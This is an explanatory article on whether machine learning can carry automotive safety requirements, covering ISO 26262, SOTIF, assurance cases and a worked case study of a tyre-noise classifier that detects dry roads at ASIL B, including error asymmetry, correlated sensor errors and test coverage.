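# Is Machine Learning Practical for Safety-Relevant Functions? The Assurance Case for a Simple Learned Classifier

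## What must be shown before software may carry a safety requirement?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model reproduces a set of examples. Engineers use it where they cannot write down the rules, for instance to find pedestrians in a camera image. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data in this way instead of being written out by a programmer. Carmakers use a growing number of learned components, and some supply information to functions that brake or stabilise the vehicle. Such functions are safety-relevant because a wrong output can contribute to harm to people.

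The car industry has a settled procedure for conventional software in safety-relevant functions. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first issued in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers the functional safety of road vehicles. It is the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Aviation, railways and nuclear power follow similar procedures. All of these procedures were developed for software that people write to a specification. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the British engineering institution IET, describes the result as a gap, because AI developers use methods so different from the recommended ones that they cannot demonstrate conformity with accepted good practice and need some other safety argument.

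### From a hazard to a grade

The IET, using wording from ISO's general safety vocabulary, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. ISO 26262 defines hazards more narrowly, counting only harm that comes from malfunctioning behaviour (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017). This restriction matters a good deal for learned components, for reasons given below.

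For each hazard, the engineers set a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement on the vehicle. They refine the goal into requirements on functions, then on technical subsystems, and finally on individual pieces of hardware and software. Software carries a safety requirement when this process assigns one to it. ISO defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so the engineers don't have to show that the risk is zero. The grade of the requirement determines how much care they must take to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

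To find the grade, engineers rate each driving situation in which the hazard could occur on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death). Exposure is the probability of being in the situation at all, and runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high). Controllability is whether the driver or other people involved can still avoid the harm, and runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the three ratings into a grade. When all three classes are 1 or above, the table matches the sum of the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the highest Automotive Safety Integrity Level, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, for Quality Management, which means that ordinary quality processes are enough.

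Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, worked through this procedure for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. In one of their situations, a driver swerves and brakes hard at over 100 km/h in heavy traffic, and a brake malfunction turns the car in a way the driver did not intend. The injuries could be fatal (S3) and the driver could hardly recover (C3), but such manoeuvres are uncommon (E2), so the sum is 8 and the grade is ASIL B. In another, the driver brakes hard at medium speed in heavy traffic and loses control of the car's forward motion. Severity and controllability are the same, but hard braking in such traffic is common (E4), so the grade rises to ASIL D. The corresponding safety goal is "Prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions", and every requirement that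 engineers derive from it inherits the ASIL D grade.

The grade therefore applies to a hazard of a particular system in its surroundings, and it can change when the surroundings change. Becker and colleagues gave unintended turning only a B partly because they assumed that the driver still had working steering. They noted that the same hazard might receive a higher grade in an analysis of the steering itself. The grade also depends on judgement. For unintended acceleration, the analysts could not agree whether one situation was C2 or C3, and a difference of one class changes the result by a whole grade.

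The ASIL determines how rigorously the software must be developed. For each ASIL, ISO 26262 lists methods for designing, reviewing and testing software, and marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or optional. For example, running two independent copies of a computation in parallel is highly recommended at ASIL D, recommended at C, and optional at A and B. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the underlying principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The developers do not measure how often the software fails. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) makes the same observation about functional safety standards in general. These standards contain numerical failure targets, but engineers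 apply them only to random hardware faults. Engineers treat every software fault as systematic, meaning that somebody made a mistake that can in principle be found and removed.

### When nothing is broken

A fault is something broken or wrongly made, such as a corroded contact or a line of code with the wrong sign. A system has a functional insufficiency when every part works as built but the result is still unsafe, because the specification left something out or the design's performance is limited. For example, a pedestrian detector with a damaged memory chip has a fault, but if the chip is sound and the detector overlooks a person half hidden by an umbrella, it has a functional insufficiency. The umbrella is the triggering condition, the circumstance in which the detector's limitation causes wrong behaviour.

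ISO 26262 covers faults and assumes that the intended function is safe as long as the system does what its designers meant it to do. A companion standard, ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers functional insufficiencies. In its introduction, ISO (2022) lists their typical causes: a function cannot perceive its environment correctly, a function copes badly with variations in sensor input, or a decision algorithm behaves unexpectedly. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning, and it includes the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in the standard's scope.

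The border between a functional insufficiency and a systematic fault is partly a matter of convention. ISO concedes that the first could be read as a case of the second, and justifies the separate standard by saying that the remedies differ. A programmer can simply correct a wrong sign in the code, but an engineer who learns that a detector misses partly hidden people may have to collect more data, add another sensor, restrict where the function operates, or accept a remaining rate of misses and argue that it is low enough.

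Most learned components need both frameworks. The processor that runs the model can fail, and the code around the model can contain ordinary bugs, so the methods of ISO 26262 still apply to them. Someone must also show that the model is accurate enough even when nothing has failed. The ASIL gives little help with this because it prescribes a level of rigour against faults. An engineer cannot determine from "ASIL B" alone how many misclassifications per thousand hours are tolerable.

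### Why learned components fit badly

The 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues is the standard early account of the mismatch. Its counts are based on the first edition of ISO 26262 and are now out of date, but learned components still have the properties it described.

The most basic difficulty is the specification. Development under ISO 26262 follows a V: engineers work down from requirements through architecture to code, checking each step against the one above, and then back up through matching levels of testing. This works only if the requirements state completely what the software must do. For a learned component, a set of examples replaces part of the requirements. Examples are a poor substitute because a specification covers a potentially infinite number of inputs, while a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative and often contains few of the rare situations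 in which people get hurt. Reproducing the training examples does not verify the model either, because the algorithm forced it to match them and its behaviour on other inputs remains unknown.

Salay and colleagues concluded that partial specification is still possible. Engineers can state the high-level requirement, such as "identify pedestrians", and trace it to a hazard. They can specify what the training data must contain and check the data against that. They can also write down partial properties. For example, if pedestrians are always under nine feet tall, a conventional program can reject taller detections. But nobody can fully specify much of perception. People also recognise pedestrians partly from examples, and no one has a complete set of rules from which to write a conventional program instead. Requiring a full specification would therefore rule out such functions altogether.

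Code review reveals little about how a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, will behave. The program that executes the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a reviewer can read every line and still have no idea whether it will recognise a cyclist, because that depends on numbers set in training. Retraining on a slightly different data set can also produce a model with a very different internal structure, so the results of an earlier review may no longer apply. Some other types of model are easier to review. Salay and colleagues contrast neural networks with a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities. Their example forecasts the weather, and its elements have names like "temperature" and "precipitation type" that a reviewer can follow.

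Because of these two obstacles, about 40 per cent of the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 prescribed for individual software units did not apply to learned components at all, according to a 2017 analysis. Some of these losses are harmless. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. Other techniques carried over unchanged, such as tests at the boundaries of the permitted input range, which do not require the tester to know how the component works inside. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly belonged to the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

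A year later, Salay and Czarnecki examined the obstacles separately. They weighted each verification or testing method by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it, and calculated what share of the total weight remains under two conditions.

| Condition | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

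These are the authors' yes-or-no judgements about each method, and they show how many methods remain usable, not how much safety remains. By this count, a specification makes nearly all the testing methods usable. Verification, which here includes inspections and walkthroughs, suffers most when people cannot interpret the model. An engineer who can choose a simple, readable type of model, and whose task is narrow enough to specify at least in part, starts from a much better position than one who must train a large neural network to recognise pedestrians.

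Even with a better specification and a readable model, some error rate always remains. Salay and colleagues advise designers to assume that a learned component will periodically fail. Developers can estimate the error rate from test data, but the estimate is statistical, and the rate in service may differ. Adler and Klaes compare typical error rates with the target for SIL 4, the strictest grade of IEC 61508. The target is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, but models for common classification tasks typically misclassify between one input in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures.

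That comparison is too harsh for most real cases. Few functions need SIL 4, and not every misclassification is a dangerous failure. If only one direction of error can cause harm, or if the system combines many readings before it acts, dangerous outputs can be far rarer than single misclassifications. The figures still show that a safety case needs an explicit argument about the rate. For high ASILs, Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data alone would ever make the rate low enough. They also called for protection around the component, such as a second recogniser trained on different data, or a limit that lets the component choose only among actions already known to be safe.

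### What an assurance case adds

If the prescribed methods only partly apply, a developer can no longer prove safety by showing that they have all been completed. Many researchers and several newer guidelines, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, therefore use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Adler and Klaes follow the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines an assurance case as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports the contention that its top-level claim is satisfied. It includes the argument, the supporting evidence and the explicit assumptions.

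Developers who follow ISO 26262 already produce something similar to an assurance case. Their safety case is a record that runs from hazards through safety goals and requirements to test results. But much of the reasoning behind the prescribed methods stays implicit, so an auditor can check that every document exists without asking why the documents together make the vehicle safe. Adler and Klaes observe that this becomes a problem once the assumptions behind a standard no longer hold, such as the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple. An assurance case makes the reasoning explicit so that other engineers can challenge it.

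Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a diagram language for doing this. It links claims, reasoning steps (which it calls strategies), assumptions and items of evidence. Adler and Klaes mention a component that detects with an infrared camera whether a worker is in a certain area of a plant, and a small illustrative fragment for such a component could read as follows:

- Claim: the component reports the area as empty only when no worker is in it.
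- Strategy: argue separately for each condition that could hide a worker from the camera, such as posture, distance and hot machinery in the background.
- Assumption: workers' clothing lets through enough body heat for the camera to register.
- Evidence: test recordings for each of those conditions, with the number of workers missed.

In a full diagram, the strategy would split the claim into a smaller claim for each condition, each with its own evidence. If the plant then issued insulated jackets for winter, the test recordings would still be accurate, but the assumption would be false and the claim would no longer be supported. Because the assumption is written in the diagram, someone may notice the problem, and the manufacturer can turn the assumption into a restriction on what workers may wear. An obvious weakness in the strategy is that the list of conditions may be incomplete. The fragment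 also doesn't specify how many missed workers would be too many. GSN makes such gaps easier to find but doesn't fill them, so a neat diagram can still contain a bad argument.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, reports significant debate over whether a convincing safety argument is possible at all for complicated functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. The IET expects a relatively simple system to be easier to justify, so a simple function is the sensible place to look first. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues published an assurance case for one in 2021, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*. The classifier detects from tyre noise whether the road is dry, and it has an ASIL B requirement. Their work lets us ask under what conditions engineers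 can make such a case for a learned component with acceptable effort, which is a more precise question than whether machine learning is safe.

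## What does the tyre-noise classifier do, and how can its errors cause harm?

Burton and colleagues call their classifier Tyre Noise Recognition. While the car is moving, it classifies the road under the wheels as dry or not dry in real time. "Dry" means that there is no material of any kind between the tyre and the road surface, so damp, snow-covered and sand-covered roads are all "not dry", although they offer very different grip. The chassis and powertrain controllers use the result as one more source of information about how much force the tyres can transmit, and adapt their settings to it.

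### From the microphone to the chassis

Microphones inside the wheel housings pick up the noise of the tyres on the road. They record only a certain range of frequencies, and the system then compresses the recording for transmission. Both steps lose information. If damp and dry asphalt differed mainly in frequencies that the microphones do not cover, or that the compression removes, no classifier could recover the difference. The team therefore treated these losses as possible causes of wrong answers and addressed them in the assurance case, for instance with a mathematical analysis of what the compression discards.

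Next, the system reduces the sound to features, a smaller set of numbers that describe it. The classifier compares these features with a learned typical dry sound, reports dry if the two are close enough, and otherwise reports not dry. The team checked whether the features still distinguish dry roads from wet ones, because a careless reduction could give a dry and a wet recording nearly the same numbers.

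The system must also filter out brief disturbances, such as loose gravel hitting the wheel housing, without filtering out the continuous sound of a gravel road. A continuous layer of gravel is material between tyre and road, so by the definition above the classifier should output "not dry" on such a road.

Finally, the chassis control logic chooses settings that suit the reported surface, and actuators apply them, for instance by adjusting the suspension or the spoiler. The classifier's errors can cause harm only through these settings, so the engineers can limit the harm in the control logic.

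The microphones also pick up sound only from road that the tyres have already reached. When the car drives from dry asphalt onto a wet stretch, the control logic keeps the dry settings until the system has recorded, processed and classified the new sound. Even an error-free classifier's output would lag briefly behind a change in the road surface, which is one reason processing speed matters.

### Why the team used learning

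Burton and colleagues chose machine learning because the classifier had to meet strict real-time limits and handle a wide range of sound patterns. Besides the usual difficulty of writing down the rules, they mention that a hand-written algorithm may need too much computation.

Schmiedel's German dissertation (2023), *Indirekte Schätzung des Fahrbahnnässegrads zur Detektion von gefährlichen Fahrzuständen*, shows what the hand-written approach involves. It describes a system he investigated at Porsche that estimates how wet a road is from the vibrations of spray hitting the car's body. He used a band-pass filter, which keeps one range of frequencies and discards the rest, and looked for the range in which wet and dry roads differ most. The filter can separate wet from dry, but signal strength also depends on speed, tyre tread, steering angle and sensor position. An engineer has to correct for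 all of these to convert the signal into a water depth in millimetres. Speed is easy to correct for because the car already measures it, but tread pattern has a complicated effect and tread depth is hard to measure on a moving car.

Schmiedel wanted to know the water depth. A two-way decision needs less than that, and a short fixed procedure for it is at least conceivable. A patent in the European Patent Office's register, *Method and system for real-time estimation of road conditions and vehicle behavior* (2021), describes a method that uses the high frequencies of the tyre noise to decide whether the road is dry. If it is not, the method uses the low frequencies to tell wet from damp. The abstract does not specify how either analysis works. Designing them is the difficult part, because a threshold that suits new summer tyres at 80 km/h may be wrong for worn winter tyres at 140 km/h.

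Training on recordings replaces much of this hand-tuning, but it cannot supply a measurement that the car lacks. If no sensor measures tread depth, the learned classifier's output on worn tyres will depend on whether the training recordings included worn tyres.

### Wet Mode, the likely production background

Porsche had already put acoustic sensors into the front wheel housings of a production car, the eighth-generation 911, which it presented in November 2018. According to Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain*, the car's Wet Mode function uses these sensors to pick up the spray that the tyres throw up. The system can therefore detect standing water after the rain has stopped, when a windscreen rain sensor would register nothing.

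An infographic, Porsche's *Weltneuheit* ("world first"), divides the response into three stages. The system first detects the wet road and prepares the stability and traction control, which then intervene earlier and more sensitively. Next, the display informs the driver and recommends switching to Wet Mode. The other changes follow only if the driver switches:

- The engine builds up torque more gently and responds less sharply to the accelerator.
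- The anti-lock brakes begin to regulate at lower thresholds.
- The controlled lock between the rear wheels acts less strongly, and all-wheel-drive cars send more torque to the front.
- The cooling flaps open and, from 90 km/h, the rear spoiler extends, so that the car tends to run wide in a bend instead of swinging out at the rear.

Burton and colleagues do not name a product, but there is fairly good evidence that Wet Mode used an earlier version of their classifier. Both systems come from Porsche and listen from inside the wheel housings. In the preface to his dissertation, Schmiedel thanks Michael Unterreiner, a co-author of the 2021 paper, as one of his supervisors at the company. The dissertation's catalogue abstract names the 911 of this generation as the first application of the spray-based system.

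However, the two tasks differ. Porsche's *Against the tides* (2019) describes Wet Mode as detecting "significantly wet" roads from the amount of spray. A merely damp road may throw up too little spray to trigger it, but the 2021 classifier must not classify that road as dry. *Water Music*, an article in Porsche's magazine *Christophorus*, explains that Wet Mode ignores sand, dirt and pebbles because their frequency pattern differs from that of water. This suits a system that warns of water, since a warning on a sandy road would be a false alarm, but a layer of sand is a good reason for a system that confirms dryness to withhold the answer "dry". A common origin is plausible, but the public sources do not establish that the two systems share an algorithm.

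Wet Mode is still a useful comparison for the consequences of an error. If it misses a wet road, the car keeps its normal settings and the driver gets no warning. The driver is then about as safe as in a 911 without Wet Mode, unless he or she has come to rely on the warning. By contrast, a function that relaxes its precautions when the classifier outputs "dry" can leave the driver worse off than with no classifier.

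### How the requirement rose from QM to ASIL B

Earlier versions of the classifier improved chassis performance within limits that the engineers had built into the vehicle function. These limits restricted how far the control logic could act on the classifier's output, however wrong it was. The remaining risk was small enough that the hazard analysis gave the classifier only QM requirements.

The same limits also reduced the benefit, because a function that may adapt only slightly to a dry road gains little from knowing that the road is dry. The team therefore evaluated the effect of loosening the limits. Safety then depends more on the classifier, so it received an ASIL B requirement that it "shall not provide the result dry" when the road surface is not dry.

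Burton and colleagues publish the grade but not the severity, exposure and controllability ratings behind it, so the ratings here are invented. Suppose that on a dry road the function lets the car slide a little further before the stability control steps in. If the extra slide is tightly limited, a wrong "dry" delays the intervention so little that most drivers could easily correct the slide. The analysts might choose S2, E3 and C1, which add up to 6 and give QM. With a looser limit, the car can swing out much further, and the ratings might become S3, E3 and C2, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. The grade changes because the vehicle uses the classifier's answer differently, even though the classifier, its training and its error rate are the same.

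The manufacturer can therefore keep the limits, accept a smaller benefit and avoid most of the work of an assurance case, or loosen them, in which case it must show that the classifier can be trusted. The 2021 paper evaluates the second option and does not report a production release.

Schmiedel's measurements give some idea of how bad a wrong "dry" would be in practice, although he collected them for another purpose. He fitted five Porsche 911s with optical water-depth sensors, and drivers used the cars in commuter traffic for half a year. The cars recorded about 64 hours on damp or wet roads. Whenever the anti-lock, traction or stability system intervened, he calculated the friction coefficient, which is roughly the force the tyres transmitted divided by the weight on them. On a dry road it is usually close to 1. On damp and wet roads without de-icing salt, the median was 0.89 and most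 values lay between about 0.7 and 1.1.

On many wet roads, a driver would not notice if the classifier wrongly reported "dry". Schmiedel observes that with good tyres, a good surface and little water, the loss of grip is hardly perceptible in everyday driving. The danger comes when conditions change suddenly, or when the driver has to brake hard or swerve and the car does not respond as expected. A false report therefore causes harm only when it coincides with a demanding manoeuvre on a surface with poor grip. The driver does not choose when such a manoeuvre is needed, and settings made for a dry road would then leave less margin.

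The classifier cannot recognise only flooded roads either, because it would miss many of the situations in which its answer matters. In Schmiedel's measurements, water films thinner than half a millimetre were much more common than deep ones. In two German accident collections, he attributed about 0.5 per cent of the accidents on wet roads to aquaplaning alone, meaning that the tyres had floated on the water. His filters excluded accidents at night and on most types of road, so the true share is probably higher, but many wet-road accidents clearly happen without the tyres floating.

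The ASIL B requirement applies to the whole signal path, so the team also had to develop the hardware and ordinary software using the ISO 26262 methods for that grade. Faults in these parts need to be considered together with the classifier, because their effect depends on what the classifier is designed to detect. If the microphone failed, a detector designed to pick up spray would find none and could report a dry road. The 2021 classifier reports dry only when the sound resembles a dry tyre, so silence should lead to "not dry", but tests would still have to confirm this for each kind of failure.

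### Only one of the two errors is dangerous

With two kinds of road and two possible reports, there are four outcomes.

| Actual road | Classifier reports dry | Classifier reports not dry |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Correct: the car uses the available grip | False not-dry: the car is more cautious than it needs to be |
| Not dry | False dry: the car uses settings for grip that may not be there | Correct: the car uses cautious settings |

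A false not-dry reduces performance somewhat but doesn't violate a safety goal, because the cautious settings are also acceptable on a dry road. Wet Mode offers general support for this, since the driver can select it at any time and it doesn't limit the engine's maximum power or the top speed. A false dry is the only error that violates the safety requirement. The 2021 paper treats dry as the "positive" class, so it calls this error a false positive.

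This asymmetry gives the system a safe state, a condition it can switch to when its output is uncertain without creating an unreasonable risk. Here the safe state is to assume that the road is not dry. When the sound is ambiguous, the classifier can mark its output as invalid, and the chassis control then acts conservatively. The engineers can also shift the processed signal towards the typical not-dry sound where necessary, so that borderline cases are classified as not dry. Many functions have no safe state. For example, a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind.

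A device that always reported "not dry", the safe state, would meet the safety requirement, but nobody would buy it. The classifier must also recognise dry roads often enough to justify the cost of the microphones. Every measure that makes a false "dry" rarer is likely to make a false "not dry" more common, so the developers have to monitor both error rates.

### What combining readings can and cannot achieve

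The system combines samples from several sensors and over several time steps before it reports "dry". If the predictions conflict, it chooses "not dry". Burton and colleagues call this a pessimistic decision strategy.

How much such a rule reduces errors depends on how the errors in the readings are related. Suppose, as an invented example, that six readings must all indicate dry before the system reports dry, and that each reading is wrong 1 per cent of the time on a road that is not dry. If the errors are independent, so that one wrong reading makes another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all six are wrong is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. If the readings always go wrong together, the probability is still 1 per cent, which is ten billion times as high.

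Real sensors will fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that in one wet-road case in a thousand, a common cause makes every reading wrong, and that the remaining errors are independent. Each reading is still wrong 1 per cent of the time. The following table compares the results for different numbers of readings. Its last column assumes that each reading is correct on a dry road 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors.

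| Readings that must agree | False dry, independent errors | False dry, common cause in 0.1% of cases | Dry roads reported as dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | about 0.1% | 86% |
| 6 | 10⁻¹² | about 0.1% | 74% |
| 12 | 10⁻²⁴ | about 0.1% | 54% |

Three readings are enough to bring the rate down to the 0.1 per cent that the common cause sets. Further readings make the function less useful and leave the danger almost unchanged. With six readings the system recognises only about 74 per cent of dry roads, and with twelve little more than half. If the errors on dry roads also occurred together, six readings would still recognise 95 per cent of them. Correlated errors would therefore improve the classifier's results in a test of its usefulness on dry roads while making it more dangerous on wet ones.

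The classifier's errors are likely to have common causes. Samples a fraction of a second apart come from the same tyre on nearly the same piece of asphalt. The tyres on a car are often of the same make and similarly worn, and every wheel runs at about the same speed. If a certain worn tyre sounds dry on a certain damp surface, several microphones may pick up the same misleading sound for as long as the car is on that surface.

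In Schmiedel's test-track measurements, the signal from vibration sensors in the wheel housings rose with speed, levelled off and then fell, although the road was still wet. He attributes this partly to turbulent air that slows the droplets and partly to a film of water on the wheel housing's lining, which cushions the impact of new spray. He fitted deflectors to lead the water around the sensors, which strengthened the signal on both sides of the car but did not remove the effect. His sensors measured spray rather than tyre noise in general, so the result does not transfer directly to the 2021 microphones. But it shows that sensors in similar positions can lose part of their signal together at high speed, when the loss is most dangerous for the driver.

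Sensors on the sill, the strip of bodywork below the doors, did not show this damping. If the system has to cover a wide range of water depths, Schmiedel recommends placing sensors in the wheel housing for thin films, on the sill for moderate ones and under the car for deep water. He also thinks the estimate should combine several methods, with his system as one of them. A sensor that works on a different principle, or at least in a different place, is less likely to fail for the same reason. The system could also suspend its estimate in conditions it handles badly, such as sharp steering, but the function would then be available less often.

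The pessimistic rule is therefore a sensible precaution, but engineers cannot calculate how much it helps from the error rate of a single reading alone. They also need to know which conditions could make a wet road sound dry at every microphone at once, and how often a car will encounter them.

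## Which road conditions must the classifier handle?

Burton and colleagues added a domain analysis near the start of the ISO 26262 process and used it to search for conditions that could make a wet road sound dry. A test engineer cannot tell from the safety requirement alone whether worn winter tyres on damp cobbles need a separate test.

### From three influences to a domain model

The sound that reaches the microphone depends mainly on three things in the environment: the tyres, the road surface, and the medium that carries the sound, mostly the air around the wheel. The team identified these from the physics of the microphones and the signal processing, and from their experience with the earlier QM version.

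They then broke each influence down into physical properties, such as the rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions of tyres. They gave each property a set of values that can physically occur. Tyre sizes, for example, include only those that manufacturers produce. The domain model consists of all feasible combinations of these values. Burton and colleagues publish only a few of the properties, so an outside engineer cannot check the list for omissions.

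The list also depends on the sensor. A domain model for a camera would have to include daylight, shadows and headlights, none of which matter for a microphone. If the team changed the sensor, they would have to return to the domain analysis, which is one reason they describe their process as iterative.

Engineers can search the domain model's combinations for triggering conditions that would lead to a false dry. They can also check coverage, meaning how much of the model the training recordings and the tests include. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) recommends writing down coverage requirements before collecting data. One of its examples, for a self-driving vehicle, requires samples from all times of day and under four named kinds of light. A similar requirement for tyre noise might specify recordings of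 damp asphalt at several tread depths. Without it, a classifier could score well because most of the recordings came from ordinary tyres on ordinary roads.

### Too many combinations to test

Even for this fairly simple function, the domain model contained more combinations of conditions than the team could test. The team gives no figure, but a small invented model shows how quickly the number grows. All five road coverings in the invented model count as "not dry", since the tests are meant to find cases where the classifier wrongly reports a dry road.

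| Influence | Property | Five values |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre | Rubber mixture | Mixtures 1 to 5 |
| Tyre | Pressure | 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.7, 3.0 bar |
| Tyre | Width | 245, 265, 285, 305, 325 mm |
| Road surface | Paving | Smooth asphalt, coarse asphalt, porous asphalt, concrete, cobbles |
| Road surface | Covering | Damp film, standing water, snow, sand, gravel |
| Medium | Air temperature | −5, 5, 15, 25, 35 °C |

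Six properties with five values each give 5⁶, or 15,625 combinations. At ten minutes per test, that is about 2,600 hours of driving. Adding a seventh property would multiply the total by five, and giving the original six properties ten values each would raise it to a million. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes must handle seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, for a total of 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are harmless.

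Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of tests. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) defines it as requiring the test set to contain every combination of values for every two properties, but not necessarily every combination for three or more. The invented model has 15 pairs of properties with 25 value combinations each, which makes 375 pairs of values. Each test covers 15 of them, so 25 tests could be enough if no pair of values appeared twice.

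Such a set exists. If the values of each property are numbered from 0 to 4, each test is defined by two of these numbers, *a* for the rubber mixture and *b* for the pressure. The values of the other four properties, in the order of the table, are the remainders when *a+b*, *a+2b*, *a+3b* and *a+4b* are divided by 5. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the test uses mixture 2 at 2.7 bar on a 325 mm tyre, on porous asphalt with a damp film at 25 °C. There are 25 ways to choose *a* and *b*. Any two of the six values determine both numbers, so every pair of values from two different properties occurs in exactly one test.

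In practice the team would need a few more tests, because some of the 25 tests combine snow with 25 or 35 °C. They would have to replace those tests and cover the feasible pairs from them in other tests.

Pairwise testing can miss errors that occur only when three properties have particular values. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports dry only when the tyre has the lowest pressure, the asphalt is coarse and the road is damp. The 25 tests include each pair of these values but never all three together. They combine the lowest pressure with coarse asphalt only under standing water, the lowest pressure with a damp road only on smooth asphalt, and a damp road with coarse asphalt only at the highest pressure. The tests cover 500 of the 2,500 possible three-value combinations, or 20 per cent, and covering them all would take at least 125 tests. The set also tests each pair only once, which reveals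 little about how often the classifier errs under those conditions.

The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes from conventional software. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) cites empirical evidence that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all software failures. This is less clearly true of learned components. A programmer's code often fails at a branch that depends on two or three settings, but a trained model may combine all its inputs in every calculation. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised using such coverage measures for deep neural networks.

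### Cutting the list by expert judgement

Burton and colleagues instead had experts consider how each property affects the sound, whether the property might depend on others, and how much it matters for the classification and for safety. They tested only the smallest and largest tyre sizes. They treated other combinations as irrelevant because they found no joint effect on performance beyond the effects of the individual properties.

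Testing only the smallest and largest values of a property still leaves many combinations. In the invented model, reducing tyre width from five values to two leaves 6,250 combinations, and doing the same for pressure and temperature as well leaves 1,000. Paving and covering have no smallest or largest value, so this method cannot reduce the number of values to test for them. Starting from one standard case and changing a single property at a time needs only 25 tests, the same number as in the pairwise set. But those tests cover just 135 of the 375 pairs, because each test keeps at least five of the six properties at their standard values.

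The tyre-size shortcut assumes that a medium tyre is never worse than both extremes. This is plausible for tyre width but does not hold for every property. For example, Schmiedel's spray signal was strongest at middle speeds, which tests at only the lowest and highest speeds would have missed. A few tests with medium tyres would show whether the assumption holds for width.

The argument depends more on the assumption that properties do not interact. Suppose the classifier reports "dry" when a sound's distance from the learned dry sound is below 10. The following invented distances are for a damp road, where the classifier should never report "dry".

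| Tyre | Distance if the effects simply add up | Distance if the properties interact |
|---|---|---|
| New and narrow | 20 | 20 |
| Worn and narrow | 14 | 14 |
| New and wide | 17 | 17 |
| Worn and wide | 11 | 8 |

An engineer who tests wear and width separately sees only the first three rows. The classifier passes all three tests in both columns, so the engineer cannot tell which column is true. But if the properties interact, the classifier reports dry for the worn, wide tyre.

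Combinations matter even without an interaction. If the threshold were 12 instead of 10, the worn, wide tyre would cause a false dry in the middle column too, although neither wear nor width would cause one alone. The engineers can predict this by adding the individual effects, but only if they recorded the distances and not just whether each test passed.

There are physical reasons to expect some interactions. Tread grooves carry water away, so wear probably changes the sound more on a wet road than on a dry one. The classifier's design partly accounts for such interactions by using a fitted formula to adapt its typical dry sound to the current driving situation. Burton and colleagues do not publish the measurements behind their judgement that no relevant interaction exists. Failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that none exists unless someone has looked systematically.

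They also argued that the classifier's output changes gradually as a factor such as tread depth changes, which let them run fewer field tests. Gradual change helps estimate results between the tested values of one factor, because a tread depth of 4 mm should give a result between those for 3 and 5 mm. But it does not rule out interactions between factors. The product of two quantities also changes gradually, yet the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other.

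Interactions are a familiar problem in camera-based recognition. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, describe a system that recognises people in front of buildings but not in front of parkland. Testers who vary only the person's size, colour and shape will miss this failure. Tyre noise is a much narrower signal than a street scene, so interactions may well be fewer and weaker. Still, a pairwise test set would have been an easy way to check the experts' judgement, at least for the properties a test team can control.

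### Conditions that nobody listed

The team's known triggering conditions came from the domain analysis and from difficult cases that turned up in field tests. They added these cases to a permanent set of tests that they could repeat after later changes. They also had to consider triggering conditions that were still unknown, either because a property was missing from the domain model or because the experts had simplified it too far.

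Field tests on test tracks and public roads were the main way to find conditions missing from the model of road conditions. Suppose a car classifies a damp stretch of road as dry, and the engineers look up the tyre, paving, covering and temperature. If the classifier handles other recordings with the same values correctly, the model does not explain the error. The cause might be a new kind of paving that the model does not distinguish from ordinary asphalt. The engineers would then add a value or a property, collect recordings for it and test again. Burton and colleagues refined their model in this way whenever its parameters could not explain an anomaly.

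This only works if somebody notices the error. Drivers often would not notice when the classifier wrongly labels a road as dry, so the test team needs an independent record of whether the road was dry.

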